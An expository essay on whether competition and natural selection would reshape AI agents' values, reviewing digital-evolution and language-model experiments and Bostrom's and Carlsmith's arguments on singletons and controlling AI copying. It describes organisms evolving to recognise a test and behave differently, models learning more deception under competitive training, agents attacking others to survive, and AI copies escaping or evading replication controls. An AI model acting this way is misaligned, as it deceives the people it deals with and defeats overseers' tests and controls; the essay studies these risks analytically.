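The ecologist Tom Ray built an early example, called Tierra, in 1990. Its organisms were short programs that copied themselves inside a computer. Copying errors produced variants, and the system deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most mistakes. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing, though Ray had expected to tinker with it for years. Some programs evolved into parasites, which lacked the instructions for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. This made them shorter and quicker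 to copy. Other programs became immune to parasites, and "hyper-parasites" used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. Cooperating programs also evolved, and so did cheats that exploited them.

These programs were selfish in Hendrycks's sense, though they were far too simple to want anything. Parasitism was possible only because Ray's system let programs run each other's code, though he did not reward it.

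Evolving programs can also evade a test. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He measured every new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria had always used the same inputs in the test, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying themselves until the test was over.

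Ofria then made the test inputs look like the normal ones. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so a mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment.

Boudry and Friederich saw no good reason to expect agents to hide a growing trait from their breeders for many generations. Ofria's organisms did so without knowing they were being tested, but they had a great many generations to find a flaw in a test that never changed.

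### Competition without inheritance

More recent experiments use language models, and many of their titles mention evolution or survival. Some put a model in a competitive situation, where it acts on what it has already learned from human text. Others change the model's weights or instructions based on its success. Few let successful variants leave more successors that inherit their traits than other variants do, as natural selection requires.

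*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested language models in a grid world where agents spend energy to act and die when it runs out. In one test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models did so in 50%. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

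When the experimenters told GPT-4o in one added sentence that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct. It seems at least as likely that the model was acting out its prompt, which gave it the option to "attack and kill" others for their energy. The samples also look tiny. Every percentage in the results is a multiple of one sixth, so GPT-4o may have attacked in five of six trials at first and in one of six after the sentence was added.

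In another test, the experimenters told agents to fetch treasure. Nearly all the models complied when the path was safe. When the path crossed poison, GPT-4o complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. The experimenters had warned the agents in the prompt that poison would soon kill them, so an agent may have turned back to survive, or only because it expected to die before it reached the treasure.

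Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied how hard it was for agents to survive. Sixteen agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food, traded and fought, and each had to use up a fixed amount of food per turn to stay alive.

| Food cost per turn | Trades | Turns played | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 60 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.2 |
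| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |

Pasichnyk compares the peak in trade to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, according to which people and animals perform best under moderate stress. But under the harshest pressure, the agents died so quickly that they had little time to trade. They traded about twice as often per turn as agents under the mildest pressure. The peak comes from a single run.

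Pasichnyk also ran one game in which survival was easy but agents competed for mates. Eight agents could propose reproduction and eight others could accept or refuse. No agent attacked another, compared with 76 and 85 attacks in the two survival games with the same food cost. However, the mating game also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and a new option to send messages, so the lack of attacks may have had other causes. Only three offspring were born, far too few for selection to change the population, though they did inherit attributes such as strength and speed from their parents.

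Agents in other simulated worlds also respond strongly to their circumstances. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use energy to generate text, and they shut down when it runs out. When the experimenters changed the setting from competitive to cooperative, agents began donating energy to revive others, and some shut down as a result. The agents in *OpenLife* (2026) had to earn their running costs, and they responded by saving, waiting and changing strategy. But people repaired their failures, and some of the agents knew about the research and discussed it.

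*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to evolution, because its agents can spend energy on offspring that inherit their personality traits with mutations. In one episode, an agent repeatedly took energy from a neighbour. The neighbour took some back in self-defence, and the first agent then started a log of the thefts. This shows how a language model may act when energy is scarce. To demonstrate selection for theft, the experimenters would have to show that thieves left more offspring than other agents and that those offspring also stole.

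### Agents that change after success

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about the news. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

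Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

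The false claims may have been a side effect of training rather than the reason a pitch succeeded. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but the trained model beat the untrained one only 50.08% of the time. Llama did learn to sell better, and the improvement carried over to real people, who preferred its trained pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

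The experiment also left out most of the consequences that discourage lying. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not check a claim, return a disappointing product or warn anybody else. El and Zou measured only what the models wrote, not what they wanted. Their result supports Hendrycks's worry about markets where nobody can verify an agent's conduct, but the models changed through training rather than natural selection, since no model left more copies than another.

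In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), two agents bid for a client's work in each of 50 scenarios, and only the bidders knew their true abilities. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, one revision raised a Qwen model's win rate from 12% to 56%, and its bids became more deceptive.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is evolutionarily stable, meaning that other strategies could not spread through a population of deceivers. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had no population of successor agents and each agent revised its instructions only once. Deception was also common from the start. Even when the instructions did not mention it, all six models made at least one false claim in at least 84% of single-round sessions. Competition seems to have made some agents better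 at a kind of deception they already practised.

### Prompts that evolve in a market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set out to create natural selection among language-model agents. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem, such as finding the difference between two products of five-digit numbers.

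Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, mistakes carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or fragment of a word) they wrote. In either market, an average agent from the first round would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. A language model wrote the new agent's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

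Over ten runs in the first market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the second, it fell from 37% to 10%, while the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Late prompts in the first market included instructions to double-check calculations, and one in the second began "You are a silent calculator".

The agents could not have planned this, because they did not know the rules of their market, had no memory of earlier rounds and never learned whether their answers were right. The model that rewrote the prompts did not know the rules either.

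Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a population without money, replacing two randomly chosen agents each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This could have been chance, but it may mean that rewriting a prompt tends to make it more careful. This population shows the transmission term of the Price equation by itself. In the market that charged for tokens, selection was strong enough to overcome any tendency toward more careful prompts.

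An earlier experiment lacked this control. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game of repeated donations for ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those running GPT-4o, but the advice could have caused these changes without selection.

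Much of the token market's result was indeed built into its design. Right and wrong answers earned the same reward, so agents did better by answering quickly and wrongly than slowly and correctly. Pilgrim and colleagues also chose arithmetic because they knew language models do it better when they write out their working. Few customers would keep paying for sums that are wrong nine times out of ten. The experiment is more relevant to work that customers don't check, where an agent could lose a useful trait because it is expensive.

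In eight of the ten runs with charges for tokens, the whole final population descended from one founder, so any quirk in that founder's prompt could have spread, whether or not it saved tokens. But all the agents used the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 weights, so selection could not have changed any final values the model itself may have.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), agents inherited two traits: the language model that supplied their strategy and an attitude, such as selfishness. Agents played games in groups of 4 or 64, and traits spread according to the rewards they brought. After 2,000 generations, the populations had settled into fluctuating mixtures of types. The experimenters wrote the list of attitudes, so selection could change only how common each one was. Attitude made the least difference to strategies from Gemini, so selecting for attitude would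 have less effect on those strategies.

### Written principles under selection

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) comes closest to testing the evolution of values. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna ran 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. A short written constitution guided each farm's decisions. In every round, farms paired up to make beer and decided how much to give to people and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms then closed, and new ones took their places. The more a farm had invested, the more likely it was to gain a new farm, which inherited its constitution.

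Farms could read each other's constitutions before agreeing to trade, so they could refuse partners whose principles they disliked. Chassang tried four starting constitutions, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each:

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to people | Total beer given to people | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people at least half | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't commit to sharing | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
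| Also refuse partners who aren't selective about their own partners | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| As above, but relax the rules when others share little | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Sharing declined under all four constitutions. Under the first three, it averaged about 6% in the last 20 rounds. Many farms kept some language about helping people but weakened it, added conditions or crowded it out with notes on which seeds grew best. Farms were also still refusing many trades at the end, although little sharing remained for the refusals to protect.

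A simple calculation from Chassang's theory suggests why strict rules fail. Suppose strict farms give away half their beer, selfish farms keep all of theirs, and each kind can trade only with its own. If selfish farms are rare, they rarely trade, so they die out. Once they make up more than a third of the population, they grow faster than the strict farms and take over. Relaxing the rules when sharing is rare helps by keeping generous farms from putting themselves at a severe disadvantage while they are outnumbered.

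Chassang designed the game so that helping people conflicts with growth, since beer given to people never helps a farm grow. In Lo and Zhao's terms, people offer no rewards and restore nobody. The experiment therefore tests how long generosity lasts if helping people is a disadvantage, but it can't show whether that is true in a real economy.

Some of the decline may also have causes other than selection. In each round, every farm had a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch. If each of a constitution's ten slots is equally likely to be chosen, a given principle has a 2.5% chance of being overwritten in a round. Even if farms spread at random, it would survive 100 rounds only about 8% of the time, unless a later revision restored it. Every farm also revised its whole constitution each round to include useful lessons. All four treatments combined this rewriting with selection,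 so we can't tell from comparing them how much each contributed.

The constitutions were closer to values than the arithmetic prompts were, because they specified whom the farms should benefit. But they were still instructions to a model whose weights never changed, so a farm that gave beer away may have been following its instructions without caring about people.

Chassang sees signs of similar inheritance in a real incident in 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents exchanged techniques on an improvised message board. About ten hours after the board appeared, a new agent read an earlier agent's notes and adopted its mistaken belief about how the evaluators scored their task. The new agent then organised hundreds of other agents. Ideas spread between the agents, but the reports Chassang cites don't suggest that any agent copied itself in full.

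### Tests that select for harmful beliefs

Eicher's simulation, which used no language models, let harmful beliefs spread if they scored well on a test. In the simplest version, the outcome depended mostly on how closely a belief's score was related to its true value. About 35% of the final beliefs were harmful but scored well when score and value were uncorrelated, and none were when the correlation was perfect. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but had little effect on the final share of these beliefs.

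The rise from a tenth to 32% in Eicher's later runs is smaller than it appears, because the tenth includes only beliefs from one mostly harmful cluster, while the 32% includes every belief that is harmful and scores well. Some beliefs from the other clusters were probably both harmful and high-scoring from the start.

Eicher also tried several remedies. When evaluators gradually became better at telling good beliefs from bad ones, the share of harmful, high-scoring beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. Changing the test to target common harmful beliefs lowered the average true value. Combining both measures with mutation worked best, cutting the harmful share by 8.7 points and raising true value with no significant loss in scores.

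These results follow from assumptions about how tests work, and Eicher did not measure the assumed quantities in any real AI. The simulated beliefs also can't respond to a test, whereas a language model may notice that it is being tested.

### Language models that copy themselves

In all the experiments with language models so far, people wrote the software that did the copying. The small models in *Self-Replicating Language Models* do more of the copying themselves. Given a fixed prompt, each model writes out a program of about 1,800 characters, its "genome". Running the program trains a new model to write out the same genome. The new model sometimes gets a character wrong, and these errors are the mutations.

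In the first three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. Every mutation was fatal, because almost any change to such a short program breaks it. The experimenter then added comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. One mutant with "evs." in place of "ever" in a comment passed the error on to all 20 of its offspring.

These models have learned only their own genomes, so they have no values to study. It would also be hard for a large model to reproduce in a similar way. Training a child of even one of the smallest ordinary language models took billions of tokens and days of computing, and the child acquired only part of its parent's knowledge.

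A model that copies its weight file exactly avoids this problem, but its lineage can't evolve. Selection also pushed the small models toward exact copying, because most mutations are harmful and models that copy accurately leave more working offspring. A lineage that reached perfect accuracy would keep whatever values it had at that point.

When selection acted on only part of the genome, that part adapted while the rest drifted. If the same holds for larger systems, a value that never affects how often an AI is copied would change at random until copying became exact, and then stop changing.

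## What would stop selection from acting on AI values?

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are variation, differences in fitness and inheritance, and selection stops if any one of them fails. Inheritance is harder to remove directly than the other two, because owners want a new copy of an agent to behave like the old one. Proposals aimed at inheritance therefore try to control who may make copies.

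### Exact copies

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers how a society of uploads (digital copies of human minds) might prevent unwanted mutations. Uploads could check several times that a copy matches the original before running it. Error-correcting codes, which add extra data so that a computer can find and repair mistakes, could make copying errors negligible. Engineers could also encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that almost any random change would destroy the machine.

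Agents that want to guard their goals would have reason to take such precautions. Suppose an accident in training makes the first very capable agent want paperclips. If every later agent is an exact copy, they will all want paperclips too. Exact copying can therefore support the arbitrariness claim, because it protects the first agent's values from selection, whatever they are.

Exact copying of values would stop selection only if there were one lineage of agents. If an agent that wants to make paperclips and an agent that cares about people both copy themselves perfectly, the lineage that grows faster still takes a larger share of the population. Exact copying may even help selection, because if agents learned to protect their values, developers could no longer offset selection by retraining them.

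Selection can't favour a type that doesn't exist. Lo and Zhao show that if human controls end and conditions favour giving no help, the population in their model moves towards the least helpful type present. If every lineage helps people at least 60% of the time and no new types appear, competition can't push the average below 60%, but a single lineage that never helps would remove that limit.

Bostrom thinks some people alive today, if they became uploads, would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Their lineages would exist from the start and would multiply even if nobody's values ever changed. He sees no way that is both practical and ethical to remove these people from the population.

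New variants can also arise without copying errors. Bostrom's uploads might combine parts of different minds, add new abilities or pick up new ideas, and any of these could change what they want. AI development has similar sources of variation. Retraining a model to negotiate better might make it less honest. A new architecture may be unable to use the old weights, so developers would have to instil the values again. Rival developers start from different data and have different aims, so a company that perfectly preserved its own models' values would still face competition from other developers' models.

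Bostrom suggests that an agent could guard against some of these changes with a "safety pact". Before an upgrade, the agent would copy itself and give the copy authority to reverse the upgrade within a set time. This would catch only changes that the copy could recognise in that time. Preventing every dangerous variant might require a society to ban all experiments and improvements, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself.

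### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

People could change which variants succeed instead of preventing variants from arising. Bostrom fears that competition will favour agents that give up everything except work, perhaps including consciousness. A government could tax those agents and subsidise the ones that still value things like friendship and art. It could let the work-only agents continue, since they might produce wealth that everyone could use, as long as it ensured that they left enough room for the rest.

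For example, suppose a country has two equally wealthy groups of agents. Those that make time for friendship and art grow by 3% a year, while those that only work grow by 5%. If the government transfers one percentage point of growth from the second group to the first, both grow by 4% and stay equally wealthy.

But an equally wealthy neighbour with only the second kind of agent and no such tax would grow by 5% a year. The first country's share of their combined wealth would fall from half to about 28% after a century, and to less than 1% after five centuries. Selection would have stopped among agents within the first country but would continue among countries. If the first country's leaders foresee this, they may abandon the policy long before the country has lost much.

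Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the top level. It has no outside competitors, so it can accept slower growth without losing ground, but it has to stop internal rivals from overthrowing it. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that nearly everyone shares and that includes rules for its own enforcement.

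Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect whatever people value, even though they can pay for it themselves. Agents that only work may grow powerful enough to rob the others or get laws passed in their own favour. The other agents' values may also change over time. And even if a million people want joyful beings to exist in the distant future, each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each may spend the money on something else.

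The argument for a singleton is strongest if protecting these values slows growth for a very long time and faster-growing powers can use their wealth to take over. A country that taxed fraudulent agents might become richer, and it would then need no singleton to keep the policy. Bostrom's examples, art and friendship, are harder to protect because he assumes that they take time away from production.

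### Agreements and early leads

Several powers could agree to adopt the same tax, though it would be difficult to make the agreement last. If both countries in the example did this, each would grow by 4% and keep its share. Bostrom would count a stable alliance of this kind as a singleton, so he does not insist on a single government.

A small member that cheated to grow slightly faster than the others would take a long time to become dangerous. If a country with 1% of the world's wealth secretly grew by 5% a year while everyone else grew by 4%, it would take about 480 years to own half. If those were monthly rates, it would take 40 years. The other members therefore have time to respond if they can detect the cheating and are willing to act.

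Advanced agents may be better than people at keeping agreements. Bostrom speculates that they could inspect each other's minds and commit themselves permanently to an alliance. If a war broke out, rival coalitions would bargain for supporters, and some less efficient agents might join the winning side in exchange for permanent protection. Those agents could then survive, even though we would expect them to die out from simple ecological reasoning. Bostrom doesn't recommend waiting for such a war, which would be destructive and might kill everyone.

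Hendrycks suggests that AIs could help people restrain other AIs, much as human groups band together against a would-be tyrant. This works only if no single AI is stronger than all the others combined and the AIs do not turn on the people they are meant to protect.

Agreements work best when everyone loses from competition, as in most arms races. An agent with locust-like values would have little reason to sign one, so Carlsmith thinks other powers would have to prevent anyone from creating such an agent, or at least stop it from growing.

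Selection could also stop if one power got so far ahead that later competition didn't matter. But a lead in wealth may be temporary. If a power starts with 99.9% of all resources and grows by 3% per period while its rivals grow by 5%, they catch up after about 359 periods. The lead would be permanent if the power could claim nearly all the resources that will ever exist and defend them with little effort. It would also be permanent if the power used its early strength to stop rivals from growing, but then it would have become a singleton.

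### The danger of ending competition

Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to keep locust-like values from spreading, but he finds this frightening. The controls might limit reproduction, technological progress, military power and the settlement of space. He compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

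People who propose such controls tend to imagine the best version, but Carlsmith warns that they might get a totalitarian state, or an incompetent monopoly that stops anyone from discovering anything better. Controllers would also need extraordinary foresight, because competition can reappear among factions inside any system. Bostrom accepts much of this. He ends his paper by warning that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he writes in *What is a singleton?* (2006) that singletons can be good, bad or neutral.

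Some people worry less about who takes control. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that a surprising number of its early readers thought even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of leading to a very good future. They expected that, under reasonably good conditions, the dictator would work out what is truly valuable and come to want it.

Forethought doubts that reflection would lead people to the same values. Two people who start with slightly different moral views could reflect for a very long time, with excellent AI advice, and end up much further apart, even if neither makes a factual or logical mistake. If Forethought is right, a singleton's values would depend heavily on who created it and how they chose to reflect. Ending competition would then mean that the winner, rather than selection, shapes AI values.

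### Controlling who can copy

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the biologists who warned about evolvable AI mainly recommend that people keep central control over the copying of AI systems, and that this control be "absolute and complete". In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing what selection rewards. These proposals aim to keep AI in the breeder scenario.

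Rana and Singh suggest ways to put such control into practice. Developers would digitally sign each approved variant of an agent, which lets a computer check that nobody has altered it, and could later revoke their approval. Independent logs would record an agent's riskiest actions, and tests would check that the agent still accepts being shut down when its circumstances change. Signatures help only on computers that refuse to run unsigned agents, so the owners of data centres would have to cooperate.

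The biologists ask for complete control because incomplete control selects for agents that can evade it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a ban covers 95% of the world's computing power. Agents that obey it make no unauthorised copies, so every unauthorised copy comes from an agent that reached the other 5%. The ban greatly reduces the computing power available to such agents, but it also ensures that the ones that spread are good at evading it. Whether the ban makes people safer depends on whether those agents can use that 5% to gain more computing power.

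Even a small failure rate matters when there are many lineages. If each of 1,000 lineages has a 0.1% chance of escaping in a given year, and the escapes are independent, the chance of at least one escape that year is about 63%. In one of the tests of unauthorised copying that Müller and colleagues cite, AI systems did it by exploiting security flaws in other computers. Hunting down every escaped copy could be difficult. Boudry notes in Quillette that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

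Partial control can still be worthwhile. If it delays the first escape by ten years, defenders have that much longer to prepare. Exact copying could also limit the damage, because escaped copies that can't change can't get better at hiding, though they could still do harm with the abilities and values they already had.

Under central control, selection continues, but the controller's standards replace those of the market or the open internet. If each country has its own controller, the countries may compete by approving more ruthless agents, as Bostrom's argument implies. Complete control would therefore require either a singleton or an agreement strong enough to prevent this competition.

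### Whether values are fixed before or after competition

Selection has little influence on values if someone fixes them early, by both making copies exact and ending competition between lineages. In the earlier example, a fitter variant starts at 1% of the population and needs about 99 generations to reach half. If someone fixed the population's values after ten generations, the variant would make up only about 1.6% of it. If they fixed them after 200 generations, it would make up about 99%.

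The final mix of values would depend mostly on what developers happened to create in the first case and on what competition rewarded in the second. A short period of competition among AIs that redesign themselves daily could therefore have more effect than decades of competition among today's models.

Fixing AI values early is also risky, because people may not yet know which values they would endorse. Forethought considers an early lock-in, an event that permanently limits what later generations can achieve, one of the main things that could prevent a very good future. But if AIs compete while people take time to reflect, selection may change the AIs' values before that reflection is finished.

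People might be able to end harmful competition first and decide on values later. Bostrom says a singleton could allow new ideas and experiments, because it could still intervene if one turned out badly. It could also postpone settling distant parts of space until it knew how to keep the settlers loyal to its basic laws. This would give people time to reflect, if the singleton let them change its aims.

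Timing also matters if people rely on rewards for helpful AIs instead of on a singleton. Lo and Zhao find that if good incentives are in place before human controls end, selection favours some help from then on. If the incentives come later, helpful lineages lose ground in the meantime. Suppose helpful and unhelpful lineages start out equal, and the helpful ones fall behind by 5% per generation for 100 generations. Their share drops to about 0.6%, and if new incentives then give them a 5% advantage, they need about 105 generations to get back to half. If the last helpful lineage disappears during the delay, incentives can't restore helpfulness until somebody builds another helpful lineage.

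## Would values shaped by selection be worse than arbitrary ones?

Ending competition among AIs early could preserve arbitrary values, while ending it late could preserve values shaped by selection. Which outcome is more dangerous depends on what the winners would do with the world.

Consider three futures. In one, a training accident produces an agent that wants only paperclips, and it takes control of everything. In another, a hundred agents with unrelated final values share the world and stop competing. In the last, competition has gone on for so long that only the values that spread best remain. On simple assumptions, the results would be:

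| | One paperclip agent | A hundred agents with varied values | A population shaped by selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people survive? | No, unless they help to make paperclips | Yes, if an agent that cares about them can protect them | Only while sparing them pays |
| Do agents compromise? | There is nobody left to compromise with | Yes, because most of them lose from conflict | Only while compromise helps them spread |
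| What are resources finally used for? | Paperclips | Many different things | More growth |
| How much suffering is there? | Whatever making paperclips involves | It depends on what the agents want and can agree on | As much as helps agents compete |

The paperclip agent would be about as bad for people as any agent could be, because it would have a use for the metal in their cities and the land under them. Agents shaped by selection might even be safer for a while, since those that still need people have a reason to keep them alive. The case that selection is worse rests mainly on the other three tests.

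### What competition could remove

Bostrom describes two ways competition could remove what makes life worth living, without predicting that either will happen. He wants to undermine the belief that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has done so until now.

In the first scenario, uploads save money by renting abilities instead of maintaining their own. An upload that rarely does its accounts can rent an arithmetic module. Later it rents a language module, and eventually one that makes its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose out to cheaper competitors. The result could be an economy more intricate than today's, but with nobody in it who feels anything. Bostrom admits that bundles of abilities resembling a human mind may turn out to be the most efficient, but he sees no strong reason to expect it.

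In the second scenario the workers are conscious, but they do nothing except work. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population, and software can multiply very quickly. If uploads doubled every week and the economy doubled every year, average income would fall to about a nine-hundredth of its original level in ten weeks. In practice, copying would slow down before then, once a typical upload earned barely enough to pay for its own computer and couldn't afford to take time off.

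Art and play might survive if they helped agents compete. Biologists explain some extravagant behaviour as a signal that is hard to fake, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can sustain. Bostrom doubts that much art and play would survive this way. Many such displays attract mates, and software can reproduce without a mate. An auditor could also inspect an agent's abilities directly instead of relying on displays. And a display can use up resources without having any value, as when Kwakiutl chiefs on the northwest coast of North America competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

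Agents that keep up such activities might lose influence without disappearing. Suppose they start with 1% of the world's wealth and grow by 3% a year while everyone else grows by 5%. After 500 years they are 2.6 million times richer than when they started, but their share of the world's wealth has fallen below a millionth. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the other agents would have used up resources that could have supported better lives.

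Bostrom compares these outcomes with a future run by agents that value what we do. An economy of unconscious modules is not much worse than a universe full of paperclips. Selection makes the outcome worse mainly if the alternative included agents that wanted something good.

### Bargaining with an agent that wants the race

Agents with opposed values can still gain from a deal, even if neither likes what the other will do with its share. Suppose the paperclip agent and an agent that cares about people race to settle 100 galaxies. Each reaches 50 but burns half of them for speed, so it has 25 left for its own purposes. If both agree to slow down, each still gets 50 and can use them all.

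An agent with locust-like values might accept such a deal, though Carlsmith thinks it would refuse because it wants to burn the galaxies. If the locust-like agent cares only about how many galaxies it consumes, the caring agent could offer it 60 and keep 40. The locust-like agent would then consume ten more than it would have in the race, and the caring agent would have 40 to use instead of 25.

Making the deal last is the harder problem. Once the locust-like agent had consumed its 60 galaxies, it would want the other 40. The paperclip agent would also like more than its share, but every weapon it builds uses metal that could have been paperclips, so it gains from a treaty that limits weapons. An agent that values expansion for its own sake may not regard building weapons as a loss. The caring agent would have to defend its galaxies forever, and the resources it used for defence would not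 help anyone.

But selection won't necessarily produce agents this difficult. If two lineages can make binding agreements and a third can't, the first two avoid losses from fighting each other and may outgrow the third. Carlsmith himself is optimistic that better technology will help agents avoid many conflicts in which everyone loses. Agents shaped by selection might therefore compromise readily with each other, as long as each has something the others need or fear.

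### What variety is worth

Suppose an agent with arbitrary values has a 1% chance of really caring about people. If one agent takes over, people have a 1% chance of getting everything. If a hundred agents have independently chosen values and equal shares of resources, the chance that at least one of them cares is about 63%. In both cases, caring agents control 1% of resources on average. But the second case is much better for human survival, since even a hundredth of one galaxy could support far more people than are alive today.

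The calculation is less encouraging if the AIs' values aren't independent. AIs trained on similar text by similar methods may all care about people or all fail to.

Trade can let an agent with a small share of the wealth have a larger effect. Suppose the other 99 agents use workers that suffer, because those workers are 0.1% cheaper than painless ones. The caring agent could pay all 99 agents to switch for about a tenth of its wealth. Forethought thinks that such trade, among agents of whom only some are trying to do good, is the most likely route to a future that achieves most of what is possible. It adds that this will work only under the right conditions, and that such a future is unlikely if nobody aims for it.

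The philosopher Will MacAskill, who writes for Forethought, once estimated that the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

Selection could stop this from working, because if caring agents grow more slowly than the others, their share of the world's wealth eventually becomes too small to pay anyone to change. This is the clearest way selected values could be worse than varied arbitrary ones. It does not apply to the comparison with a single paperclip agent, because there a good value had only one chance to appear.

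Selection doesn't always reduce variety, though. Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, points out that plankton compete fiercely for the same light and food, yet no single type has replaced the rest. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for others, and when one type becomes common, its rivals evolve to exploit its weaknesses. Something similar could allow many kinds of AI to coexist. But plankton vary in how they compete, and AIs could vary just as much in their methods without any of them caring about anybody.

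### Suffering

The paperclip agent does not want to hurt anyone. It would cause suffering if that helped it make paperclips, and its takeover might be terrible. But afterwards it would have no enemies to fight, and its factories might contain nothing that can feel.

Selection wouldn't make AIs value suffering for its own sake either, but competition among them would continue, and war and drudgery might too. Pain helps animals avoid injury, and something like it might make some AI workers more effective. Carlsmith suggests that people may feel about such a world as they do about nature today, which some admire and others find horrifying.

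Workers may also be unable to protest. Forethought observes that many groups won better treatment by organising, striking and speaking up for themselves, which chickens can't do. Developers could design digital minds that never complain. Firms would have reason to prefer them, so competition would favour minds that don't complain, whether or not they were content.

Whether selected values would be worse than arbitrary ones depends largely on whether minds shaped by competition would be conscious, which Carlsmith considers an open question. Agents that want to expand through space have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and perhaps any intelligent agent that models itself has experiences. If so, a selected population would contain far more experience than a universe of paperclips. The population would be better than the paperclips if most of the lives in it were worth living, and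 worse if they weren't.

Varied arbitrary values are also risky. A hundred agents are more likely than a single agent to include one that cares about people, but also more likely to include one that enjoys cruelty. An agent could also create suffering, or threaten to, to extract concessions from the agent that cares.

### How competition produced kindness

The main reason to hope for better values is that selection has already produced creatures that love their friends and look after strangers. Millidge made this argument at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, in response to Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander fears that competition will eliminate every value that doesn't help its holder win. Millidge replies that human values came out of harsh competition.

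Millidge argues that selection favoured affection and friendship because people who worked together defeated people who fought alone. It also favoured anger, which makes people punish cheats, and envy, which makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies then developed these drives into ideas such as justice, honour and democracy, which help larger groups cooperate. Millidge thinks many mammals have similar drives and that a society of AIs might develop recognisable versions of them. He is less hopeful about relaxing the competition, because he expects values under little selection pressure to drift in random directions that nobody would like.

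He lists six conditions for this to happen, and he is unsure whether AIs would meet them:

- **Similar power:** a coalition has to be able to restrain any member that tries to dominate. One AI might become stronger than all the others together.
- **Gains from cooperation:** people want many things at different times, so they usually have something to trade. An agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers have less.
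- **A risk of cheating:** much of human morality exists to prevent deception and betrayal. AIs that could read each other's minds might cooperate without it.
- **Memory and reputation:** agents must remember how others behaved. AIs could be better at this than people.
- **Communication:** large groups need to exchange a lot of information. AIs might send each other their internal states instead of sentences.
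- **Limited computing power:** people follow rules like "do not steal" because they can't calculate the best action in every case. A powerful AI might calculate exactly when stealing pays.

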